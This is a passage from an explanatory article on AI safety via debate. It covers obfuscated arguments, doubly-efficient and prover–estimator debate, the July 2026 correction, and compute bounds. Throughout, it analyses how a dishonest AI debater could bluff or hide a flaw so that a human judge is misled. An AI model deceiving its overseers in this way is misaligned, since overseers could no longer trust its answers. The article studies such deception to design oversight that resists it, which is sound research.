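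A mismatch between an argument and how the debater actually reached the conclusion is also an unreliable sign of obfuscation, because honest arguments often have the same mismatch. Experts use shortcuts learned from experience, and in front of a layperson they have to justify the shortcut or do without it. Barnes gave Filan the example of a physicist who has found that thinking about energy usually works better than adding up forces. The physicist has no logical argument for this, only the many problems she has solved. An AI system could in principle defend such a habit by claiming that it worked on a certain share of the first half of its training data and a certain share of the second half, and inviting its opponent to dispute either figure. But it won't have kept those records, and going through the data again for every claim of this kind would take an absurd amount of computation. The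 honest side therefore has a large overhead even when the liar does nothing clever.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would have found its flaws. This holds if the argument is small compared with the computation used in training, or if it is robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong. Later protocols, including the prover–estimator debate proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2025, rely on this kind of robustness. If the debaters can only run for polynomial time, debate is limited to the complexity class MA (short for Merlin–Arthur), in which a prover supplies a proof of polynomial length and a checker who can use random numbers tests it. This is much less than PSPACE, the class Irving and colleagues had derived for debaters who play perfectly.

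### How serious is it?

The evidence is weaker than the conclusion. Barnes told Filan in April 2021 that the team hadn't robustly shown by experiment that liars can do this. They had written a number of such arguments, looked them over and judged that a practised debater could get good at producing them. She didn't think other people should necessarily be convinced, but she was pessimistic herself and thought the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping". Barnes and Christiano give no win rates. When a commenter on the post asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, one of the team replied that they hadn't done so systematically. This gap matters because comparing the time a second expert needs to find the flaw with the time the first needed to hide it would directly measure the honest overhead.

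The same commenter wondered whether the effect was specific to physics. The reply was that an expert may well find the arguments suspicious, but the liar still wins if the expert can't explain the suspicion to the judge. Barnes later said that in a debate about mechanics, she might notice that somebody was doing things in an oddly complicated way, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable line of argument looks like, and most judges would be in that position in most fields.

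The commenter also suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. The team agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons would often come from experience, such as a feeling that one way of setting up a problem gets messy, and that debate is poor at testing such reasons. Another reader, who summarised the post for a newsletter, wasn't sure that the problem would come up in practice and thought that existing methods for making systems robust might deal with it, and one of the team asked how.

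Another objection came from a commenter who argued that most bad arguments aren't obfuscated. In their view, people mostly disagree because they have different worldviews, each nearly self-consistent, so comparing their arguments step by step won't reveal a step that both sides recognise as false. That would be a further problem for debate in politics or religion, but it doesn't show that obfuscated arguments are rare in technical subjects.

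Part of the disagreement is about what debate assumes about decomposition, which means splitting a question into subquestions until a person can answer each one. Commenters on debate distinguished two assumptions. The weaker one is that every correct answer has some decomposition in which a person could check every piece. The stronger one is that the person can also find it. Debate seems to need only the weaker assumption about people, because the debaters do the searching, but the debaters then have to be able to find the decomposition. In the primality example, a path leads to the false statement and ends at the factor, which a judge could check with one division. Bob can't use this path because he can't find it.

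Barnes and Christiano had hoped that capable AI systems could get around this, since they might have compact representations of problems that would take exponentially many steps to explain to a person. The debaters would then explain only the disputed parts. Barnes and Christiano now consider this hope too optimistic, because a system can know the answer from a compact representation and still not know which step is wrong in a long argument written in someone else's terms.

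One participant in the discussion of decompositions went further and supposed that a clever enough opponent could find a convincing rebuttal to any claim, true or false. If that's right, the honest side can't rely on being the only one with a good reply. Its advantage would have to be that rebuttals to lies take less computation to find than rebuttals to truths, and obfuscated arguments contradict this in at least some cases.

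Iterated amplification, a related proposal of Christiano's, has the same problem. In it, a person answers hard questions by handing subquestions to a model, which then learns to imitate the combined result. One of the team explained in the comments that the problem arises when a decomposition includes subquestions the model can't answer. Nobody can always tell a bad decomposition from a good one without expanding the entire tree of subquestions.

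The most practical suggestion in the comments was to have both debaters write out their whole arguments at the start, in language the judge can understand, and then let them quote from each other's text. An honest debater could search the dishonest debater's text for a contradiction or an unsupported step. A team member replied that this works and is probably close to how debates would run in practice, but only when the argument is short enough to write down in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took up this restricted case in their doubly-efficient protocols.

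## Doubly-efficient debate, where the full argument is written out

If Alice writes out her whole argument, Bob can check every line, which he can't do when she reveals only one branch at a time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a family of protocols on this idea in 2023 and published them the following year at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They call the protocols doubly efficient because the judge does far less work than the disputed computation took, and the honest debater does little more work than the computation itself, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

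*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the need with Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for New York State. Legislators sponsored and passed these laws without noticing that a few phrases gave him enormous power. If a language model drafted a law, expert lawyers would have to check all of it for phrases like these to give feedback on a single training example. An opponent as skilled as Moses could instead direct them to one sentence.

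### Write, point, check

In the simplest protocol, Alice writes the complete transcript of a computation, with one entry per step. The computation can be an ordinary program or a list of instructions in plain language, some of which call for human judgment. Bob names one entry he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on. The judge reads only those entries and checks that one step, asking a person at most one question. If the step is correct, Alice wins; otherwise Bob wins.

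Suppose the computation adds 3, 5, 4 and 6, and Alice reports the running totals 3, 8, 13 and 19. Her third total is wrong, because 8 + 4 is 12. Her fourth is also wrong, since the true total is 18, but it follows correctly from her third. If Bob names the fourth entry, the judge adds 13 and 6, gets 19, and Alice wins, so Bob has to name the third. He can always find it by running the computation himself and stopping at the first place where his transcript differs from Alice's. Everything that entry depends on comes earlier, where the two transcripts still agree, so the error must be in that step.

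By Theorem 5.3 of the paper, the honest debater always wins a debate about a T-step computation and needs O(T log T) steps, while the judge asks a person O(1) questions, a number that doesn't grow with T. The honest debater's overhead is therefore a factor of log T, up to a constant, which is the 20 or so mentioned earlier for a million steps and about 30 for a billion. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the million steps would need 116 days without a break, but the judge needs an answer about only one of them.

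This bound holds against a liar with unlimited computing power. Alice can spend a trillion steps deciding where to put the false entry, but Bob's work stays the same because he compares every entry anyway. She can't save much computation by being careless, because even a nonsense argument has to fill a million entries. Bob's computation therefore exceeds hers by at most a factor on the order of log T.

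Bob doesn't know in advance whether Alice is lying, so he has to rerun the computation even when she is honest. If a developer keeps the debate running after training, every question takes at least two full runs.

The honest debater's strategy is also dominant here, since it wins against every opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this justifies training by self-play (a model playing against copies of itself), because the side with the correct answer can always earn the larger reward, even if limited to efficient strategies. But training may not find this strategy.

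If one false answer among a million can change the conclusion, a judge who had only Alice would have to check every oracle answer, as Chen and colleagues explain. If the conclusion changes only when more than one answer in a hundred is false, a liar has to falsify more than 10,000 of the million, and a judge who checks 459 of them at random has a 99 per cent chance of finding a false one. Bob's rerun of the computation is the extra work needed to handle the cases where a single false answer matters.

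Some blockchain systems already use a similar game. They process transactions outside the main blockchain and treat the results as valid unless someone proves otherwise. Ceresa and Sánchez, in *Towards a Mechanization of Fraud Proof Games in Lean*, describe how two players narrow a dispute over a result to a proof small enough for the main blockchain to check. The disputed computations are fully specified programs, so neither player has to predict what a person would say.

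The 2023 protocol also covers questions where Alice has to find a solution first. She writes down the solution, and the debate is about the transcript of a program that checks it. The theorem for this case assumes the honest debaters already have the solution and counts only the work of checking it. Suppose Alice needs a billion steps to find a solution and the check takes a million steps. The debate adds about 20 million steps to her work, or 2 per cent. Bob doesn't have to search for a solution, because he only checks Alice's.

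### When people give different answers

So far the human-judgment oracle has given one fixed answer to each question. But people will disagree about, for example, whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. In Theorem 6.2, the paper's main result, each question therefore has a probability of "yes", and each query draws a new answer with that probability.

This gives Alice a new way to cheat. If she wrote down the answers herself, she could pick the one that helped her whenever both were possible. Bob couldn't object to any single answer, just as he couldn't object to any single flip when she reported 1,048,576 heads in a row. So the protocol has Alice state the probability of "yes" at each step, and she and Bob then draw the answer together.

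The debaters each pick a random number between 0 and 1. Questioning separate copies of them keeps either side from seeing the other's number first. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, they add up to 1.33, and the protocol keeps only the fractional part, 0.33. If Alice has stated a probability of 0.75, the answer is "yes", because 0.33 is below 0.75. As long as one debater picks at random, the result is random and the other can't influence it.

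At any step, Bob can stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability. The judge then collects many human answers to that question and compares the share of "yes" answers with Alice's probability. If the two are close enough, Alice wins. Otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob never objects, the last entry of the transcript decides the debate.

The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to collect the studies, throw out any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam results after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. Alice carries out the plan and quotes the text behind each choice. She leaves one study out and estimates a three-quarters probability that a person would see a clear flaw in it. Bob objects, and the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if about three quarters of them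 see the flaw.

### How much small errors can add up

Neither the judge nor Bob can measure a probability exactly, so both have to tolerate small errors. Alice could therefore shift every probability slightly in her favour. How much she would gain depends on the computation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number K. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than K × δ.

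A plan that asks one question and returns the answer has a K of about 1. K is still only about 2 for a plan that asks 101 questions, gets "yes" from nine people in ten on each, and returns the majority answer. To overturn that majority, Alice would have to move most of the probabilities by around 40 percentage points.

A plan that needs a million answers to all be "yes" is much more sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Suppose every answer is certain to be "yes", and Alice lowers the probability of each "yes" by one in a million. The chance that all million answers are "yes" drops from 100 per cent to 37 per cent, so K is at least 632,000. For a computation of T steps, K can be on the order of T, but no higher.

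In Theorem 6.2, the honest debater needs O(K²T log T) steps and the judge needs O(K²) human answers. The honest side wins at least three debates in five. The judge asks fewer than T questions only if K is well below the square root of T, which is 1,000 when T is a million. The O notation also omits a very large constant.

### Twenty million answers

In the paper's version of the protocol, the judge collects r = 192 × d² × log 100 answers to settle a dispute, where d is 150K rounded up and the logarithm is natural. For K = 1, d is 150, so r is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million answers to one question. This is impractical for a review of a few hundred studies, because reading the studies would be far easier.

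The number is so large because the judge accepts Alice's figure only if it is within 1/(4d), here 1/600, of the share measured from the raters. If Alice says 75 per cent, the measured share must be between about 74.83 and 75.17 per cent.

The honest debaters need even more samples. Each has to estimate the probability at every step, because any step could become the disputed one, and all the estimates have to be accurate at once. In the proof, they therefore draw 192 × d² × log(100T) samples per step. For a million steps and K = 1, this is about 80 million samples per step and 80 trillion in all. The debaters simulate the human answers themselves, so no people are involved, but the overhead relative to following the plan once is about 80 million instead of 20.

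| For T = 1,000,000 | Fixed human answers | Varying answers, K = 1 | Varying answers, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater's overhead | about 20, up to a constant | about 80 million | about 8 billion |
| Human answers for one dispute | 1 | 19.9 million | 2 billion |

These constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a real system wouldn't need anything like them. For example, the proof bounds the sampling error with a general inequality. The usual normal approximation gives about 1.9 million answers for the same precision, a tenth as many.

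The margins are also wider than necessary. In a forum reply in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, Irving (2023) said the success probabilities only need to exceed one half. If we put d = 15 instead of 150 into the same proof, a true claim still wins at least 57.6 per cent of the time and a false one at most 46 per cent. The judge then needs about 199,000 answers, or about 19,500 with the normal approximation. That is still too many for ordinary use, but a thousand times fewer per dispute than with the published constant. But a verdict that is right 98 per cent of the time then takes a majority over about 650 debates instead of about 100.

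The debaters might also avoid most of the sampling. In the theorem, the oracle returns only "yes" or "no", so the debaters must query it repeatedly to estimate a probability. A language model can output a probability directly. The overhead of honest play would then depend on how well calibrated the model is, and the proof requires an error below 1/1,200 when K is 1.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The constants in the Lean version differ from those in the paper, and they advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean ones. The Lean version makes the random draws a fixed part of the protocol, so Alice and Bob don't have to produce them together. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the code's documentation, explains that this version counts only oracle queries and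 not other computation. The Lean version also defines K for one input at a time, which makes the theorem slightly stronger. Irving called the theorem fairly simple and the paper "just a baby step".

The Lean proof confirms that the protocol works as stated for some constants of this kind. It assumes that language models can predict human answers as well as the theorem requires, so it isn't evidence that they can.

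### Why obfuscation disappears

In Barnes and Christiano's example from formal logic, Bob had to guess which of 1,048,576 claims was false, because Alice revealed only one branch. If she had to write them all down, and each was simple enough for a person to judge, Bob could find the false claim by checking them in turn, with at most one check per claim Alice wrote.

The transcript rule also stops the liar from making a claim whose full proof she couldn't write. Alice would need about 10³⁰⁰ entries to show by trial division that the 600-digit number is prime. She would have to use a shorter argument, such as a run of the Miller–Rabin test, which Bob can repeat to find the false entry. Similarly, to claim that no 128-bit key opens the encrypted file, she would have to write down up to 3.4 × 10³⁸ failed attempts or find a shorter argument.

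An honest Alice has to follow the same rule. If no key opens the file, she may be unable to defend that true claim, although with unlimited computing power she could have won with it under the 2018 rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the honest side's work, but in exchange their results no longer cover all of PSPACE. Their theorems apply to computations that a person could have checked by reading the whole transcript, whose length grows polynomially with the length of the question.

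### What the baseline leaves out

The overhead of 20 is measured against T, the length of the version that a person could check. An AI system may be able to reach the answer much faster. In the earlier example of 1,000 learned shortcuts that expand into a million steps, the honest debater needs about 20 million steps, while solving the question alone takes only 1,000, so the overhead relative to solving it alone is about 20,000.

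*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers whether the extended Church–Turing thesis limits this gap. The thesis holds that any computation can run on a standard computer with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgment and the AI's shortcuts are both computations, so a human-checkable version of an argument should be at most polynomially longer. But a polynomial can be as large as n¹⁰⁰, which would turn 10 steps for the AI into 10¹⁰⁰ for a person. The post also suggests that a checkable argument might be about as long as the model's entire training data, because the model learned its shortcut from all of it. A physicist's habit of thinking about energy instead of forces would be an example of such a shortcut.

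The theorems also require the debaters to predict human judgments accurately. Under the protocol with fixed answers, an honest Alice can lose the debate because of a single wrong prediction. If her transcript contains 10,000 human judgments and she predicts each with 99.99 per cent accuracy, she has only a 37 per cent chance of getting them all right. If she gets any wrong, a dishonest Bob can win by finding an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the protocol could tolerate debaters with only approximate knowledge of the oracle.

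People make mistakes too, so the judge may rule against a correct step. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then change some of the human answers in his favor, and Alice must still win. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors on that fraction of questions.

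Wei Dai, commenting on the post, objected that nobody could measure ε, because many of the questions we would want people to judge have no true answers to compare theirs with. The result also brings back the assumption that doubly-efficient debate was designed to remove, so it doesn't bound what the honest side has to compute.

### Going back to branches

Alice can avoid writing out a million steps by using her shortcuts and expanding only the one that Bob disputes. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models this with a second oracle, which represents what the AI systems know and people don't. Both oracles can return "I don't know". The idea extends to a chain of oracles with human judgment at the bottom, where a program can work out each higher oracle's answers using only the next, weaker oracle.

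Branching could save a lot of computation. If each level takes 1,000 steps and there are four levels, following one path down the chain takes about 4,000 steps, while writing everything out takes 1,000⁴, or a trillion. But Alice can obfuscate this kind of debate too, by giving definite answers to questions where even the stronger oracle returns "I don't know". Bob then has to expand everything, which takes the full trillion steps. A liar can therefore force more extra computation on the honest debater when branching would have saved more.

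### Planted questions

The post proposes that Bob test whether Alice can answer questions of this kind at all, by making up a similar question to which he secretly knows the answer. In the primality example, he multiplies two 300-digit primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice, which hasn't seen the debate, whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. If the copy wrongly says it doesn't, the debate continues with this new question, and Bob can lead it to the factor because he chose it. Finding two such primes takes several hundred quick tests on average, while factoring the original number is infeasible. Planted questions could therefore reduce Bob's overhead to a feasible level.

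This only works if Bob can produce such questions and Alice can't tell them from the real ones. If she can tell them apart, she answers "I don't know" to the planted question and goes on bluffing about the original.

A commenter pointed out that the copy could say "I don't know" every time. Under the rules, Bob then has to go back to the original transcript, where he still doesn't know which step is false. The reply was that one would need an argument linking the difficulty of the two kinds of question, so that always answering "I don't know" to the planted questions counts as evidence against claims about the original ones. The researchers didn't know how to formalise this usefully.

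For some problems, Bob can't construct a question whose answer he already knows. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles any input into a fixed-length number that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose Alice gets a random number and has to find a second number such that hashing the two together gives a result fixed in advance. Bob can't construct a solved example, because finding one is as hard as the problem itself. If the required result is part of the question instead, he can pick the second number first, compute the hash and ask about that result. The post suggests that planting is possible in this version because Bob can choose the output, and adds that it's unclear how to produce a convincing set of questions in general.

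Restricting debate to problems where planting is easy doesn't work well either. Suppose every type of question came up as often as its opposite. Bob could then choose any map and any route on it, and ask whichever question the route answers. But while finding a route no longer than a given length is easy, finding one longer than a given length without visiting a place twice is NP-hard, and nobody knows an efficient way to do it. The restriction would therefore require debaters to solve problems that are intractable for them.

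The discussion under the post also raises a milder and probably more common kind of obfuscation. When somebody asks for the best available option, Alice can offer the best one she has found, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. Bob can usually win if he gets more computation than she had, so a developer could run the debate twice, giving each side the extra computation in turn, and see whether the verdict changes. Giving Bob a constant multiple of Alice's computation would be enough in such cases, but not for the 600-digit number, where a search gives him nothing useful until it finds a factor.

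### Bounding the extra work a liar can cause

Theorem 5.3 limits the debaters' total computation. Some other protocols don't, but they do limit how much of it a liar can cause. Irving described one in a forum comment. It has two competing provers and uses pointers, which are references to places in a text far too long for the judge to read. The provers may have to do unbounded work to prepare, but the judge's work stays within a fixed polynomial in the length of the question. Irving wrote that "a malicious prover can't force an honest prover to do significantly more work" than an honest case would require.

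The baseline is the honest debater's own work when nobody is lying. A low ratio means that lying increases this work only by a small factor, but the baseline itself can be enormous. For the encrypted file, the honest debater might still have to search through every key. The comment doesn't quantify "significantly" or give a proof.

When the full human-checkable argument is too long to write out, Bob still needs a way to win without locating the false step. In prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025, Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's subclaims instead of having to name the false one.

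## Prover–estimator debate, where the opponent gives probabilities

When Alice reveals one branch at a time, Bob has to choose which subclaim to attack, and he loses if he chooses a true one. Prover–estimator debate removes this choice. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks the subclaim on which the debate continues and bets on whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If neither of them knows where the flaw is, Bob can express that uncertainty in his probabilities, and Alice has no bet she can expect to win.

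Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the protocol's main theorem in July 2026. The corrected version works as follows.

### The rounds and the stakes

Suppose a claim counts as true when at least three of its four subclaims are true, and the same rule applies to each subclaim. Two rounds of splitting produce 16 final claims, each simple enough for the judge to evaluate. Alice can win or lose at four points in the debate, and the stakes double each time.

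| Stage | When Alice earns points | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | A random draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer | 1/8 |
| First split | Bob's estimates for the subclaims contradict his first probability, in the direction she named | 1/4 |
| Second split | Bob's estimates contradict his probability for the chosen subclaim, in the direction she named | 1/2 |
| Judge's ruling | The ruling contradicts Bob's last probability, in the direction she named | 1 |

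At the start, Alice answers that the claim is true, and Bob states the probability that it is. A computer draws "true" or "false" with that probability, and Alice earns an eighth of a point if the draw matches her answer.

Alice then says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into four subclaims. These can be true or false in 16 combinations, and Bob gives a probability for each. The computer draws one combination and applies the three-of-four rule. Suppose Bob's first probability was 20 per cent and the draw makes the claim true, so the gap is 0.8. Alice earns 1/4 × 0.8 if she said "too low", loses that amount if she said "too high", and gets nothing if she said "about right". Over many draws, she gains only if Bob's 16 numbers imply a different probability from his first one.

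Alice now picks one of the four subclaims. Bob's 16 numbers also imply a probability for that subclaim alone, and the next round is about this probability. At the end, the judge rules on one small claim. Alice's bet earns her the difference between the ruling and Bob's last probability, and Bob loses the same amount.

To see why the stakes double, suppose Alice is right about everything and Bob lies. He says 20 per cent for a claim that is true. To stay consistent, he must give probabilities that make the claim false in 80 per cent of draws, and each of those draws needs at least two false subclaims out of four. His best choice is to spread the falsehoods evenly, calling each subclaim false 40 per cent of the time. Alice picks one and bets "too low". Bob does the same one level down, calling each of the next four claims false 20 per cent of the time. The judge rules that the last claim is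 true, and Alice earns 0.2.

Bob's error halves at each level, from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2, while the stake doubles, so he loses 0.2 no matter when the lie is exposed. If he had told the truth after the first split, he would have lost 1/4 × 0.8, which is also 0.2. Alice also gains 0.025 on average at the opening, so she ends with 0.225. An honest Bob would have limited her to 0.125, so he does worse by lying.

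### Why a bluff earns nothing

The 600-digit number shows what happens when Alice is wrong and neither debater can find the flaw. Bob knows from the Miller–Rabin test that the number isn't prime, so he gives her claim a probability of zero and she earns nothing from the opening. She then claims, as before, that each of ten intervals contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, because only the smaller of the two primes lies in the range she has to cover, so Bob gives each interval a one-in-ten chance of containing it. His probabilities make Alice's overall claim false in every draw, which agrees with his first estimate, so she has no inconsistency to bet on.

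Alice picks an interval that Bob has said is free of factors with probability 90 per cent, and again divides it into ten parts. Bob now says that all ten parts are free of factors with probability 90 per cent and that each part has a 1 per cent chance of containing the factor, which is again consistent with his earlier answer. After six rounds, he says the interval in dispute is free of factors with probability 99.9999 per cent. After about 300 rounds, only one number is left for the judge to test.

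If Alice bets that Bob's last probability is too low, she nearly always wins about 10⁻³⁰⁰ of a point, but once in 10³⁰⁰ debates she loses almost a whole point. Her expected gain is exactly zero, as it is for her bets in every earlier round. Unlike under the older rules, Bob never has to guess, and his strategy takes almost no computation.

The result depends on Alice not knowing the factor either. If she had multiplied the two primes herself, she could claim that the number is prime, steer the debate to the interval with the factor, and bet that Bob's 99.9999 per cent is too high, winning nearly a full point by exposing her own lie. A commenter asked about this case under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). Irving replied that the two debaters share the same heuristics, for example because they are copies of one model, and that the protocol needs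 a guarantee that Bob knows what Alice knows. He thinks that letting Bob read Alice's reasoning or context would provide it. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, he expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

In the theorem, Bob learns this by querying Alice's strategy on the ten intervals to see which one she would pick.

### The correction of July 2026

In the 2025 version, Bob estimated the subclaims one after another, and the computer drew each answer before he gave the next estimate. His estimate for the second subclaim was therefore conditional on the answer drawn for the first. When Alice picked the second subclaim, the debate continued with this conditional probability.

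An example with two subclaims shows the problem. Alice says that both are true, but exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Suppose the computer randomly draws "true" for the first subclaim. Bob knows that one of the two is false, so he has to give the second a probability of zero. But the draw doesn't depend on which subclaim is actually true, so the second is still true half the time. Alice picks it, bets "too low", and earns half a point on average at the judge's ruling. If the draw is "false", Bob has to say that the second subclaim is certainly true, and Alice earns half a point on average by betting "too high". Alice gains from her false claim in both cases, even though Bob has described his uncertainty perfectly.

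He can't avoid the problem by giving the second subclaim a probability of 50 per cent whatever the draw. The computer would then draw "true" twice in a quarter of cases. This contradicts his statement that Alice's overall claim is certainly false, so she would earn points.

The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true, ignoring the others. In the example this is 50 per cent for each subclaim whatever the computer draws, and Alice's bet on either earns nothing on average. Bob still gives a probability for each combination, so he can say that exactly one subclaim is false.

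This change also required changing the condition under which an honest Alice wins. The condition concerns how far Bob can shift the overall conclusion while staying close to the truth on each subclaim.

### Stability, with ninety drug trials

Suppose Alice claims that a drug works, and everyone agrees that the claim is true if more than half of 90 trials support it. Sixty of them do. Bob wants to cast doubt on the claim without being far wrong about any single trial, so he allows himself an error of 10 per cent on each.

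This barely helps him if he treats the trials as independent. He has to flip 15 of the 60 favourable trials to destroy the majority, and with a 10 per cent chance on each, that happens in fewer than one draw in a thousand. He can do much better by making his errors occur together. He sorts the 60 trials into four groups of 15 and gives each group a 10 per cent chance of being wrong as a whole, with at most one group wrong at a time. Each trial is still wrong only 10 per cent of the time, but the majority now fails in 40 per cent of draws, four times the error rate of a single trial.

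A decomposition is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the marginal probabilities can change the conclusion's probability by at most ρ × ε, however Bob combines them. The drug claim has ρ = 4, which is 60 divided by 15. The same number appears in query complexity theory as fractional block sensitivity. The three-of-four rule with four true subclaims has ρ = 2. If 46 of the 90 trials supported the drug, changing one could overturn the majority, and ρ would be 46. If the claim required all 90 trials to hold, ρ would be 90.

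The 2025 definition limited the errors in Bob's conditional probabilities instead. That ruled out the trick with the groups, which requires Bob to call the rest of a group wrong with certainty once one trial in it comes up wrong. By this measure the drug claim looked extremely stable, with errors shrinking on the way up to the conclusion. The theorem assumed that they at least halved. When errors are measured in marginal probabilities, ρ is at least 1 for any conclusion that can change at all, because Bob can always make a decisive group of subclaims fail together. The stakes in each debate therefore have to grow by a factor of ρ per round to catch a lie that Bob spreads more thinly at each level down.

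### Why instability costs usefulness but not safety

Suppose the stakes double in every round, which is right for ρ = 2, but honest Alice's only argument needs all four subclaims to hold at every level. Bob says that her true claim is certainly false. To stay consistent he needs only one false subclaim per draw, so he calls each one false a quarter of the time. Over two levels his error falls from 1 to 1/4 to 1/16, while the stakes only quadruple. Alice then earns 1/16 instead of the 1/8 she deserves, and after ten levels she earns about a millionth of a point instead of about 1/2,000.

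An honest Alice with an unstable argument can therefore earn almost as little as a liar. A dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument, because the limit on her reward holds whether or not her argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a developer can tell from Alice's average reward whether training has worked. If the reward stays low, the developer knows not to rely on her answers but has learned nothing about the questions.

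How much this reduces usefulness depends on how many true claims have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that such arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the small claims that people judge. Their construction goes back to John von Neumann, who showed how to compute reliably with unreliable parts by repeating each step and taking the majority result. But someone has to establish that the evidence is independent, and Brown-Cohen and Irving doubt that a human judge who sees three pieces of evidence could tell.

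Mathematical proofs clearly lack such support, because one false step ruins a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep this protocol for fuzzier ones. Everyday work is harder to divide. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, gives the example of a system that first interprets a question and then gathers several pieces of evidence for its answer. If it misinterprets the question, all the evidence is worthless. The theorems treat such steps as known to everyone, including Bob, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

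### What Bob has to compute

The completeness half of Theorem 6.1 applies when Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and splits each claim in a ρ-stable way. After d levels of splitting, she earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, even one with unlimited computing power. This takes her little work. For example, with four subclaims per level and ten levels, she answers 40 subclaims along the path and, at each level, picks the one where Bob's probability is furthest off.

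For soundness, take any strategy that Alice might follow. There is a Bob who holds her average reward to at most the share of questions she gets right, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small margin η. This Bob is a circuit of size

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²),

where q is the number of subclaims per split, n is the length of the question in bits, and each gate of the circuit may run Alice's strategy once. His computation is therefore a multiple of hers. It doesn't depend on how long it would take to find the flaw.

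The proof builds Bob's numbers by repeated correction. He starts by giving every combination of true and false the same probability, which is 1/16 for four subclaims. The proof then looks for a test, made from Alice's strategy, that can tell his numbers from the true answers with an average advantage of at least δ. If it finds one, it moves Bob's numbers slightly in the direction the test indicates and searches again. A standard result about gradient descent limits the number of corrections to about 9 × 2^q/δ², which is at most 14,400 for q = 4 and δ = 0.1. When no such test is left, Alice cannot recognise where Bob is wrong, so her bets gain her almost nothing.

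Bob may still be wrong about a particular question, because the theorem guarantees only that his probabilities look right to Alice on average over many questions.

In a fairly small debate with four subclaims per split, ten levels, ρ = 2 and ε = 0.05, η is ε/ρ^(d+1) = 0.05/2,048, or about 0.000024. The first factors of the bound give 4 × 2¹² = 16,384, and d² is 100. Multiplying these and dividing by η² gives a bound of about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ × n queries for Bob, where n is the length of the question in bits. He could check every final claim in the full tree with 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 queries.

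This is an upper bound with the constants left out, and nobody has measured how large a circuit Bob would need in a real debate. A much smaller one may be enough. For the 600-digit number, with 300 levels, the formula gives an absurdly large figure, although Bob's actual strategy there is trivial. But the calculation shows that the theorem by itself gives no reason to expect Bob to need little compute at any practical size.

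In this example, the bound on Bob's work stays above the size of the tree at any depth. Each further level multiplies the bound by at least ρ² = 4, because η shrinks with ρ^(d+1) and the formula divides by η². The tree also grows by a factor of 4 per level. The bound can fall below the size of the tree only if q is larger than ρ². With nine subclaims per split, ρ = 2 and a question of 1,000 bits, this happens at 54 levels, when the tree has more than 10⁵¹ leaves.

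Alice also can't simply use more subclaims. Bob has to give a probability for every combination of answers, which is why the bound on his work has an exponential factor in q. For the 90 drug trials, that factor, 2^(3q), is about 2 × 10⁸¹. Taking the majority of many trials makes an argument stable, but the bound on Bob's work is worst for this kind of split.

A second theorem turns the reward limits into a limit on wrong answers when training ends close to a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader. In the corrected proof, Alice answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrongly. Two of the five parts of this limit cover questions for which she has no stable argument or can't answer the subclaims. One covers the margin η that Bob leaves her, and two cover training that stops slightly short of the equilibrium. With ε = 0.05, this guarantees that fewer than a quarter of her answers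 are wrong. Guaranteeing an error rate below 1 per cent requires ε = 0.002, which raises the bound on Bob 625-fold to about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ times n.

If Bob picked subclaims at random, he would catch a single hidden flaw about once in q^d debates, or once in a million here. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that their protocol gives a useful training signal after on the order of ρ^d debates, which is 1,024 here. A developer would run fewer debates, but Bob would need more computation in each one.

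### A strategy that exists but that nobody can compute

The correction procedure in the proof compares Bob's numbers with the true answers, and computing those answers takes exponential time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can run it. The proof shows that a small circuit exists, and training would have to find it, or something as good, from the rewards alone. UK AISI suspects that an exponential-time procedure is necessary in general. It asks for a proof or a counterexample, and for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time procedure would be enough.

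The same list has two questions about the size of the circuit. The first is whether any of the factors for depth, branching, stability or error can be removed, or whether the bound is already tight. The second is whether other protocols can still reach honesty or correctness in equilibrium when the players have less compute, since the current protocol relies on an estimator with "a certain factor more compute than the prover".

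Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving Bob his advantage during training by updating him several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has already adapted to her. This moves some of the extra computation out of the individual debate, but there is no estimate of how many updates would be needed.

### Barnes's objections

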